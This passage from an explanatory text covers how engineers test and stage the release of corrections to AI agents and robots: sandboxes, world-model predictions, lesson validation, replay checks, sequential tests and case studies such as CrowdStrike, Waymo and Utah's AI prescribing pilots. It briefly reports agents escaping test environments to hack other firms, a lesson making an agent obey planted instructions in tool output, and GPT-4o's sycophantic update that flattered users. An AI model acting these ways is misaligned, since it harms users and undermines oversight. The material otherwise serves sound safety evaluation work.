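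Pairing crossings would be an inefficient way to use real trials on the wheel note. Even if the note is wrong, a fast crossing ends in a collision only 2% of the time, so there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 real crossings would produce no collision. Counting such rare failures takes many more live trials, which is a matter for the release decision. The engineer can learn more from a few brake tests in an empty aisle, because each one measures the disputed distance directly. If the engineer then replaced the note's 1.2 m in the simulator with the measured distances, the simulated crossings would no longer assume that the note is correct, and a collision in them would be a reason to keep the robot slow.

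## Testing a correction in a software sandbox

Many corrections concern only software, and an engineer can often test these with the program itself instead of a model of it. Suppose a language-model agent uses a warehouse's scheduling program to assign orders to robots and reserve places at the loading dock. The engineer can set up a sandbox, which is a second copy of the program and its database that is disconnected from the robots, and let the corrected agent work there.

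This sandbox can't test the technician's claim because it has no physical wheels, just as a simulator can't test the claim if it takes its stopping distance from the note. The sandbox can only show how the agent and the scheduling program handle the shorter crossing time.

### Executed and predicted outcomes

In a sandbox, the agent clicks a button, the program's code runs, and either the database changes or an error appears. A language model used as a world model only predicts the text that would appear. The prediction takes little compute and leaves nothing to undo, but it depends on the model's training and context. If the context includes a note that wrongly lists a button for cancelling orders, the model may well predict that the button works, while an agent in the sandbox would find no such button.

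In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined when such predictions are accurate enough to use. They tested predictions in five environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science tasks (ScienceWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They trained small language models on 40,000 recorded runs for each of the first three environments, 70,000 runs for the shop and 160,000 single calls for the tools. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

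They also let agents complete whole tasks inside the world model and then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the same agents' success rate when they work directly in the real environment.

| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
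|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49% | 71% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 57% | 79% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 49% | – |

Exact matching understates accuracy in TextWorld because different sentences can describe the same situation. The model really was weak in WebShop, because it had to invent search results for a large and varied catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the model from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

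Accuracy also depended on the range of behaviour in the training runs, which at first all came from GPT-4o. In WebShop, the ratio was between 0.56 and 0.82 for six of the seven agents, but only 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that more often takes actions unrelated to its goal. The researchers then trained a model for ScienceWorld on 1,000 runs from each of four agents instead of 4,000 runs from GPT-4o. For four other agents, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. GPT-4o-mini improved most, from 0.49 to 0.81, but it succeeded so rarely that this gain amounts to only four percentage points of success.

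A correction can cause the same problem as switching agents, because the corrected agent may do things that the training runs don't contain. If the software has changed since those runs, a model trained on them will also keep predicting the old version's responses.

Predictions can still be useful as a last check before an irreversible action. In WebShop, where a purchase ends the task, Li and colleagues had agents predict the result of each purchase first and continue shopping if they predicted failure. With at most two checks per task, all seven agents succeeded more often, by 1 to 16 percentage points. Allowing more checks did not always help, as GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks but only to 26% with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and behaviour until the predictions fit less well, and they recommend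 two to ten checks.

Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *PatchWorld*. They trained a smaller language model with the same method and used it to compare up to eight possible actions at every step. Its predictions matched the wording of real responses better than those of any other method they tested. Yet the agent's success rate, averaged over seven environments, was 74.4% without a world model and 63.5% with this one. In WebShop, it fell from 56% to 23%.

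The smaller model may explain part of the difference. The agent also had far more opportunities to choose an overrated action than an agent that checks only its purchases would have. A prediction can also get most of a page right but miss the detail that distinguishes a good action from a bad one. An engineer who wants to use predicted outcomes should therefore measure whether they improve decisions, and should not count them as a test of the correction.

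### Target cases, lookalikes and solved tasks

*When Should Agents Remember?* describes a procedure for testing lessons that an agent writes after a task. The procedure runs in environments where an automatic check can establish the result, for example by inspecting a database after the agent finishes.

1. The agent writes the lesson as a hypothesis. It states when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect, and which check will show whether that result occurred.
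2. The system applies the lesson temporarily, without adding it to the agent's permanent memory.
3. The agent works on eight target cases, which the lesson should help, once with the lesson and once without. These cases differ from the original task, so repeating the old solution is not enough.
4. The agent does the same with 16 lookalikes, which resemble the target cases but test whether the agent applies the lesson too widely. Most lie near the limit of the lesson's stated scope or just outside it.
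5. The agent repeats 16 tasks that it could already solve.
6. The system stores the lesson, narrows its scope once and retests it, or rejects it.

The system stores a lesson only if it meets all three conditions:

G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

Scores run from 0 to 1. G is the average gain on the target cases. P is the share of lookalikes on which the lesson lowers the score or the expected result does not occur. D, the regression damage, is the average score lost on tasks the agent could already solve. An improvement on one of these tasks counts as zero, so it cannot offset a loss on another.

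With so few cases, the limits on harm are stricter than they look. One failure among 16 lookalikes is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows none. Completely losing one of the 16 solved tasks is a drop of 0.0625, six times the permitted drop. But one extra success among the eight target cases adds 0.125, so a single lucky run can satisfy the first condition.

In one of the paper's examples, a lesson told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It gained 0.104 on target cases but failed on three of the 16 lookalikes, because it also applied when users wanted to cancel an event or add a second one. The system narrowed the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one existing event. The gain fell to 0.076, but the lesson no longer failed on any lookalikes, and regression damage fell from 0.027 to 0.008.

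The table compares the full procedure with versions that each lack one part, and with ACE, the competing method with the lowest harm, which keeps revising a written playbook. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it lowers the agent's scores on cases the researchers had set aside.

| Method | Failures on lookalikes | Regression damage | Harmful stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
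| Without lookalikes | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Without solved tasks | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| With a language model as judge instead of automatic checks | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |

Success on the original kind of task would have been a poor guide to which lessons to store. In one run, the system tested 380 lessons and stored 104. It rejected 101 others that had improved results enough on their target cases but failed on an average of 23% of the lookalikes. The stricter test did not reduce the agent's success rate on WebArena's web tasks, which was 39.8% with the full procedure and 37.4% without lookalikes.

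Overall, 3.6% of lessons were harmful, but the share ranged from 1.9% on a set of arithmetic problems to 13.1% on a test of memory for long conversations, and it was above 3.6% on ten of the 14 benchmarks. The researchers attribute the lower risk in mathematics and programming to clearer automatic checks. An engineer whose software has no reliable check should expect a rate above 3.6%.

### A lesson about the loading dock

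Suppose the warehouse's scheduling agent assigns a robot to an urgent order and then finds that the dock is full. It writes the lesson "For urgent orders, reserve the dock before choosing a robot." The engineer tests the lesson in the sandbox and allows failures on at most 10% of the lookalikes.

On 25 urgent orders, the agent produces 20 valid schedules without the lesson and 23 with it, a gain of 12 percentage points. But the lesson fails on three of 20 lookalikes, or 15%. All three are urgent transfers between shelves, which never pass through the dock, so the agent reserved dock places unnecessarily. The engineer narrows the lesson to urgent orders that leave by truck.

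Repeating the test on the same 20 lookalikes would show very little, because the engineer wrote the new scope to exclude the three failures and the lesson would almost certainly pass. Suppose the engineer uses fresh cases instead, and the gain is 0.08, none of 20 new lookalikes fail, and the agent still solves all its earlier tasks. The lesson now passes.

Zero failures in 20 cases is still weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when n = 20 and f = 13.9%. The engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%, so it could still exceed the 10% limit.

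| Lookalikes tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 16 lookalikes in the published procedure are therefore far too few to establish its 5% limit for any single lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* proves a guarantee for a stricter version, in which the confidence limits must meet the three conditions, but its main experiments use the observed rates instead.

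Testing many lessons makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. A lesson that fails on 20% of lookalikes, twice the engineer's limit, has a 21% chance of failing on no more than two of 20. If the agent proposes 50 such lessons, about ten will pass this part of the test. The gain of 0.08 is also uncertain, because it amounts to two additional orders out of 25. The size of the gain matters less than the failure rate, because a lesson with no benefit does little damage if it rarely fails on lookalikes.

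### Replaying recorded runs

An engineer who has no sandbox, or whose sandbox is too slow to run for every change, can check a correction against records of what the software did before. Two recent systems accept changes based on such checks.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes agents that reuse stored workflows on websites. Each workflow is a notebook of written instructions and code, with automatic checks before and after its steps. If the code no longer works, the agent can fall back on the instructions. The agent may repair a step during a run, but this does not immediately change the stored workflow. An offline process first removes detours and tests the proposed change against recorded runs and saved checks, with reruns where it can control the side effects. If the change passes, the system stores it as a new version and keeps the old one.

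The system also uses past records to set thresholds, such as how many successful runs a step needs before code replaces written instructions. It replays earlier decisions with each possible threshold and rules out thresholds that would have let through too many harmful changes. This check accounts for the small number of records.

The researchers tested SKILL.nb on WebArena-Verified, a revised set of 812 web tasks. Its repairs fixed 72.9% of the workflows that had stopped working and caused regressions in 4.2% of cases. Two other systems with persistent memory fixed 63% and 58%, with regression rates of 15% and 17%. These systems differ in more than their tests, so comparing SKILL.nb with and without its automatic checks is more informative. On 258 harder tasks, removing the checks increased regressions from 3.3% to 18.6% and lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%.

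PatchWorld applies a similar rule to a world model written as a program. A language model reads recorded runs and writes Python code that predicts how the environment responds to each action. The system then replays a second set of runs through the code and gives the language model a diagnosis with up to 16 of the mismatches. The language model proposes repaired versions, and the system accepts one only if it reduces the errors on the whole second set.

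The second set is necessary because a program could reproduce the first set perfectly by listing every recorded response, and such a program would be useless in a new situation. The language model receives some of the failures from the second set while making repairs, so that set doesn't stay independent. Bai and colleagues therefore kept a third set for the final evaluation.

Repairs reduced the replay errors by 79% with one language model but by only 12% with another. In a version of PatchWorld that also memorized recurring responses, leaving out the repairs lowered the agent's success rate from 72.9% to 65%. The version without this memory made less accurate predictions, but the agent succeeded more often with it, at 76.4%. In ALFWorld, however, the agent succeeded in 6% of episodes with that version and in 17.5% without any world model. Passing a replay test therefore shows that a patch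 agrees better with the records, but the engineer still has to check whether it leads to better actions.

### What replay cannot test

Recorded runs, like the warehouse's logs, can't show what would have happened if the corrected agent had clicked a different button. PatchWorld reduces this problem by selecting both successful and failed examples of each type of action for the language model to learn from. Without this selection, the agent's success rate fell by 12.9 percentage points. But selection can't supply examples of actions that are missing from the records.

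A changed action can also alter later events. If the agent reserves the dock earlier, it may take a slot that went to another order in the log, and it would then have had to schedule that order differently. El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their replay of past decisions. The replay changes one threshold and keeps the rest of the recorded history fixed, so it does not show how the change would have affected later workflows and repairs. They also do not claim that a threshold that was safe in the records will be safe for future tasks or after a website changes.

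Even rerunning the recorded action may give a different result. One workflow in SKILL.nb submits a merge request, which asks a software project's owners to accept a set of changes. Submitting it again would not reproduce the original situation because the first request already exists, so the system doesn't simply rerun the submission to test a change to the workflow. In a sandbox, the engineer can restore the database to its earlier state before submitting the request again.

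### How sandboxes differ from live systems

A sandbox can respond to new actions, but its responses are a good guide to the live system's only if the two systems match in the ways that matter to the correction. An engineer should compare them in at least four of these ways.

- The settings and software version may differ. El Hattami and colleagues let agents learn on version 15.7 of GitLab, a program for managing code projects, and then moved them to version 18.9. One system succeeded on 34.4% of tasks with its old memory and on 48.9% when it started afresh. Another dropped from 50% to 38.9%. Their memories often contained details of the old pages, such as button identifiers and positions. SKILL.nb, which could fall back on written instructions, did equally well with old workflows (61.7%) and without them (61.1%).
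- The agent may have different permissions. The merge-request workflow signs in to a local copy of GitLab with a prepared test account. If a task requires credentials or approval that the agent lacks, the system stops or waits for a person, and the evaluation does not count this as one of its abilities. The reported success rates therefore provide little evidence about how an agent reacts when a live system refuses access. The opposite difference is more dangerous, because an account with wider permissions can turn a harmless mistake into a deletion.
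- The data may be cleaner or less varied. In the repeated tests of SKILL.nb, the researchers reset the websites for each task. A live database keeps the duplicates and half-finished bookings that earlier work left behind. The improvement in WebShop after the world model received real search results shows how much missing data can matter, although that was a predictive model and not a sandbox.
- Other people use the live system at the same time. Restoring a saved copy can then erase their work, as Waghmare and Sufi found, which cannot happen in a sandbox with one user. Other people may also be hostile. One lesson in *When Should Agents Remember?* told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target cases but failed on five of 16 lookalikes, which included instructions planted to mislead the agent.

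The usefulness of the lesson about the loading dock depends especially on other users, who may take the last place while the agent is choosing a robot. If the agent is alone in the sandbox, nobody competes for the dock and the lesson may appear useless. The engineer could add a script that makes reservations at the times recorded in the live log, but the script would not react to the agent's choices as human dispatchers would.

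The isolation can also fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the targets were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

*When Should Agents Remember?* also shows how to allow for differences between test cases and live ones. If the two distributions differ by ρ in total variation, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by at most ρ. Suppose the engineer's sandbox cannot produce one in ten of the live lookalikes, for instance because they involve another dispatcher. The limit for the dock lesson then rises from 14% to 24%. Testing more cases in the same sandbox can lower the 14%, but the other ten percentage points remain until the engineer makes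 the sandbox more realistic or observes the lesson in the live system.

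## Deciding whether to release and releasing in stages

The reviewer estimated a 19.2% chance that the wheel note is wrong, and neither the logs nor the simulator could change that estimate. Someone now has to decide whether the robot may use the note, and one option is to run a brake test first.

### Release, test or hold back

If p is the chance that the note is wrong, releasing it saves an average of 10 − 60p seconds per crossing, and holding it back saves nothing. After a decisive brake test, the robot crosses fast only if the note is right, so testing first saves an average of 10(1 − p) seconds per crossing, minus a single ten minutes for the test.

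| Chance p that the note is wrong | Release now | Test first | Crossings that repay the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 1,200 |
| 10% | 4 seconds | 9 seconds | 120 |
| 19.2% | −1.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 75 |
| 30% | −8 seconds | 7 seconds | 86 |
| 90% | −44 seconds | 1 second | 600 |

The last column compares testing with the better of the other two options. At 30%, releasing without a test has an expected loss of 8 seconds, while testing first gains 7 on average. At 10%, testing raises the expected gain from 4 seconds to 9. The test helps most at one in six, where releasing and holding back are equally good. If the robot crosses the aisle 200 times a day, a test at the reviewer's 19.2% saves more time than it takes in less than half a day.

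Real tests are rarely conclusive. Suppose the technician tests the robot without a load and so misses a fifth of the cases in which the note is wrong. Each missed case loses 50 seconds per crossing, so with p at 30% the average gain falls from 7 seconds to 7 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 4 seconds, which is still better than holding the note back. Holding back is the best choice only when release has a negative expected gain or could cause unacceptable harm, and a test is impossible or would use more resources than it could save.

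### Measuring the cause instead of counting collisions

The robot could also test the note by crossing fast and seeing whether it collides. For a small failure rate f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is roughly e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when nf is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

Ruling out a collision rate of 2% takes about 150 crossings without a collision. If one collision occurs, it takes about 237 crossings. If the note is wrong, the first 150 crossings would cause three collisions on average and lose 9,000 seconds of work.

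A much weaker standard applies if lost time is the only concern. By Bayes' rule, nine crossings without a collision lower p from 19.2% to 16.5%, just under the one-in-six limit. Crossing fast is then worthwhile on average, although the note still has about a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

Braking tests in an empty aisle need far fewer trials, because each one measures how close the robot comes to the limit. Suppose ten stops from 2 m/s with a full load average 1.25 m, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If stopping distances are normally distributed, a standard tolerance calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops are shorter than 1.45 m. The note is then slightly inaccurate but harmless. With only five stops, the same average and standard deviation would give 1.54 m, which is slightly too long.

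Both methods assume that the trials represent later use. Ten stops on a dry afternoon are weak evidence about a damp morning, and so are 150 crossings that same afternoon. The technician should spread the stops over the conditions that could change the result. SureSim, which pairs simulated runs with real ones, can't replace these stops because it also needs real trials.

### Four stages and their stop conditions

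A good brake test establishes the stopping distance, but not how the robot will use that figure. A staged release exposes the remaining mistakes in an order that limits the harm done by the early ones. The plan for the wheel note might be as follows.

| Stage | Enter when | What the robot does | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Brake tests put 99% of stops under 1.5 m | Crosses slowly and logs which crossings it would have made fast | It would speed up the robot with old wheels, or use a load or speed outside the tests |
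| Supervised use | 200 logged plans contain no such mistake | Makes 20 fast crossings while staff keep people out of the aisle | Any stop exceeds 1.5 m, or the supervisor has to intervene |
| Small share | All 20 crossings went well and staff have practised switching back | Crosses fast one time in ten | Any collision, or any emergency stop over 1.45 m |
| Wider use | 150 fast crossings without a collision | Crosses fast half of the time, then always | The same events, or a change of floor, load or wheels |

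Shadow running is well suited to catching cases where an agent misreads a correction or applies it to the wrong thing, such as a planner that applies the note to the wrong robot. The developers of the sepsis policy also used shadow running.

Supervision protects people only if the supervisor can act in time. If a supervisor needs one second to press the stop button, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m before it begins to brake, which already exceeds the safe limit. Staff therefore have to approve each crossing beforehand or close the aisle. A doctor who checks a prescription before the patient gets it has more time, though the doctors in the experiment by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues would still have let some unsafe advice through.

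If a single robot returns to slow crossings after its first collision, a wrong note leads to one collision whether the robot crosses fast every time or one time in ten. The smaller share mostly delays the collision. At that share, 150 fast crossings take 1,500 crossings in all, or about a week.

Releasing a correction for a small share of decisions first prevents more harm when many copies of an agent act at once, or when failures take time to notice. Suppose an agent makes 200,000 decisions a day, the correction makes one in 10,000 fail, and staff need a day to notice. Releasing it for every decision would cause 20 failures in that day on average, compared with 0.2 if it were released for 1% of decisions.

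Before each stage begins, the team should set the conditions for stopping the release and name the person who can withdraw the correction. Once a launch is under way, it is easy to dismiss a stopping distance of 1.52 m as the effect of dust on the floor. Withdrawing the correction returns the robot to slow crossings.

### Repeated looks at the results

The 5% error rate behind the figure of 150 crossings applies to one attempt. If the team restarts the count after each collision and allows itself three attempts, a robot with a true collision rate of 2% has a 13.8% chance of completing 150 crossings without a collision, up from 4.8% with one attempt. With unlimited attempts, it is certain to pass eventually.

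The same thing happens less visibly when a team watches a dashboard and stops as soon as the numbers look good. If two versions are equally good and the team tests at the usual 5% error rate, checking at five evenly spaced points will show a false difference about 14% of the time. A sequential test avoids this by using a threshold that keeps the error rate within 5% however often the team checks.

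The lesson about reserving the loading dock can serve as an example. The engineer wants to tell an acceptable failure rate of 2% from an unacceptable one of 10%. The test keeps a score that starts at 1:

1. After each success, multiply the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.
3. Release the lesson more widely if the score reaches 20, and withdraw it if the score falls to 1/20.

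If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. A score that starts at 1, is never negative and stays the same on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A lesson this bad therefore passes at most 5% of the time, even if the engineer checks after every order. By the same argument, the engineer withdraws a lesson with a 2% failure rate at most 5% of the time.

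If there are no failures, the lesson passes after 36 orders. A test with a single check at the end would need only 29, but being able to stop early is well worth the seven extra orders. Each failure raises the number of successes required by about 19.

### A budget for risk

A team can also let the share grow with the evidence, rather than fix it in advance for each stage. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns their average rewards only by trying them. Its example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue ever fall more than 10% below its usual level.

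Let μ₀ be the average reward of the old behaviour and α the loss the company can accept. After every round t, the options chosen so far must satisfy

sum of their average rewards ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t.

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each use of the old behaviour adds αμ₀ to it, and each use of a correction that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

Suppose α is 5% and a run with the correction might earn nothing. Such a run would fall 0.95μ₀ short of the required minimum. Each run of the old behaviour exceeds that minimum by 0.05μ₀, so it takes 19 of them to make up the shortfall. The correction can first be used in run 20, and in at most 50 of the first 1,000 runs. This limit loosens as results come in. The table shows the largest share of runs that can use the correction over a long period under a 5% allowance.

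| Lowest plausible reward of the correction, compared with the old behaviour | Largest share of runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% or more | no limit |

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. It then calculates the budget with pessimistic estimates, and uses the old behaviour instead if the budget could become negative. They prove that this loses less reward in the long run than saving up a large budget before experimenting.

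The algorithm checks the budget in every round, so its confidence intervals have to hold in all rounds at once. With one alternative, 95% confidence and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the simplest formula for these intervals gives a margin of ±0.58 after 100 trials. A comparable interval that only had to hold for one check would have a margin of ±0.27.

The theory assumes that average rewards are never negative, which isn't true of a robot that can collide. If a slow crossing takes 20 seconds and counts as 1, a fast crossing under a wrong note averages −1.5, because it loses an average of 50 seconds compared with a slow one. By the same arithmetic, one crossing in 50 can then be fast. This limit protects the average, but a particular week can still go badly, since a single collision loses as much time as 150 slow crossings take.

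*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the limit to the reward actually received, for uses such as health care and investment. Under that stricter rule, the robot could cross fast only about once in 3,000 crossings. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that when actions affect later situations, returning to the old behaviour may not refill the budget immediately. For example, a robot that has blocked the aisle earns no reward for being careful until someone clears the aisle.

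A budget of this kind allows any loss to be traded against any other, which is acceptable when the losses are seconds or revenue. If a collision could injure someone, the team needs a separate rule that no amount of saved time can override.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The pilot tests a whole new policy rather than a single corrected fact, but the state also had to decide how much to allow based on evidence from elsewhere. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser cites more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand.

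ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan.

| Stage | Patients | Review | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | – |

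To move on, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The third stage could begin on 28 December 2026 at the earliest.

These conditions are clear, and a stage can't end merely because time has passed, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the company applies the 95% target to 100 prescriptions, an AI whose true agreement rate is 90% would pass about 6% of the time, while one whose true rate is exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. If none of the 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events would be 3%. With no events among 500 patients, it would be 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams should be much rarer than that, which makes the creams a sensible place to start but also means the early stages will probably not reveal any.

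The agreement rate also depends on who reviews the decisions and how. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, test an AI that renews existing prescriptions. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, doctors agreed with its decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second doctor's review. The AI would have met a 95% target only after the second review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and that the state has begun an independent review.

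The renewal pilot has a longer first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to approve renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and to check those for the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The review plan lists measures such as agreement with doctors but sets no pass marks. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which leaves open when it would do so.

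Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter raising concerns about the pilot, despite the full review in its first stage. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike had a staged release process but did not use it for the update that failed. Its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks, receives two kinds of updates. New program code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that describe new attack patterns skipped those stages because they are configuration data and the company wanted to respond quickly to new threats.

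On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had disabled millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values for one type of attack pattern. The definition listed 21, but the sensor supplied only 20. The new file was the first that required the sensor to read the 21st value, so the sensor read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

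Several checks had missed this. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The program that checked new files was built on the same mistaken assumption, that all 21 values would be there, so it didn't catch the error. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new file partly because four earlier files of the same type had worked. But none of the four had used the 21st value, so their success was evidence only about the other 20.

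A first stage would very probably have caught this failure. The file crashed the computers that loaded it, so a hundred test machines would have been enough to reveal the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files to a small group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive the files.

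Speed was a legitimate concern, since customers remain exposed to a new attack while they wait for an update. That justifies shortening the stages for urgent updates but not skipping them, because even an hour with a small group would have prevented most of the damage. The label "configuration" was a poor guide to risk. Likewise, an engineer shouldn't assume that a one-line note is safe to release to every robot just because it isn't code.

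### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its update to GPT-4o, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a small group first, but the results were misleading. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the model's automated test results looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

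The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was partly circular, in the same way as a simulator that takes its stopping distance from the note. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards on which it trained the model, then used the same kind of ratings to test it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

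In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI also admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time. A brief trial can't show the harm of flattery, because it comes from many answers that are each pleasant on their own.

OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A team that tests five corrections one by one still has to test the version that contains all five. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems like this one as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and that it may add a trial phase for volunteers. The launch rule matters more than the trial phase, because a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same favourable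 result.

### Rare harms and the first people exposed

Even a well-run stage with the right measurements can miss rare harms. If a correction harms one user in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that a stage with 500 users will include no cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the stage needs about 30,000 users. A service with a million users a day can reach that number within three days by releasing the correction to 1% of them. A warehouse or a hospital may never reach it, and will have to rely on measuring the causes of harm, as the brake test does, or on limiting how bad a failure can be.

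Early users may also use the agent differently from later ones. In its status report on the renewal pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted no serious safety incidents after about three months. But an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses that ordinary patients would be unlikely to expose, however many took part. The environment can also change after the last stage, and a correction can prove inadequate in general use, as the robotaxi company Waymo's school-bus update did.

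Releasing in stages also can't protect the first people to receive the correction. A team can only choose who they are and what extra protection they get. CrowdStrike's staff were a reasonable first group for new sensor code because they could recognize a fault and repair it. Volunteers have at least agreed to the risk, but results from healthy or skilled volunteers are weak evidence of how the correction will affect everyone else.

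The first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot have more protection than later patients because two doctors approve each prescription. In the second stage, up to a week may pass before a doctor reviews a case, so these patients are the first who could be affected by a mistake before a doctor checks for it. Patients give informed consent before they start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to exclude its liability for physical harm in its terms of use, so an injured patient can still seek compensation.

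## Noticing that a released correction has failed

When a correction fails after its release, someone has to notice the failure, find out whether the correction caused it, and decide whether to withdraw the correction. Waymo had trouble with all three when its robotaxis drove past school buses.

### Waymo's school-bus update

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for a bus like this, then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo's own account of the cause is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

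Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed the cars' world model, altering how they predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and made it move, a problem the feature hadn't caused before.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known incident of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. In October, engineers looked into a rising rate of such incidents and wrote a fix, which Waymo installed on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its updated cars handled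 these situations better than human drivers.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 of the cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quotes this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but could not check it.

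NHTSA opened the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

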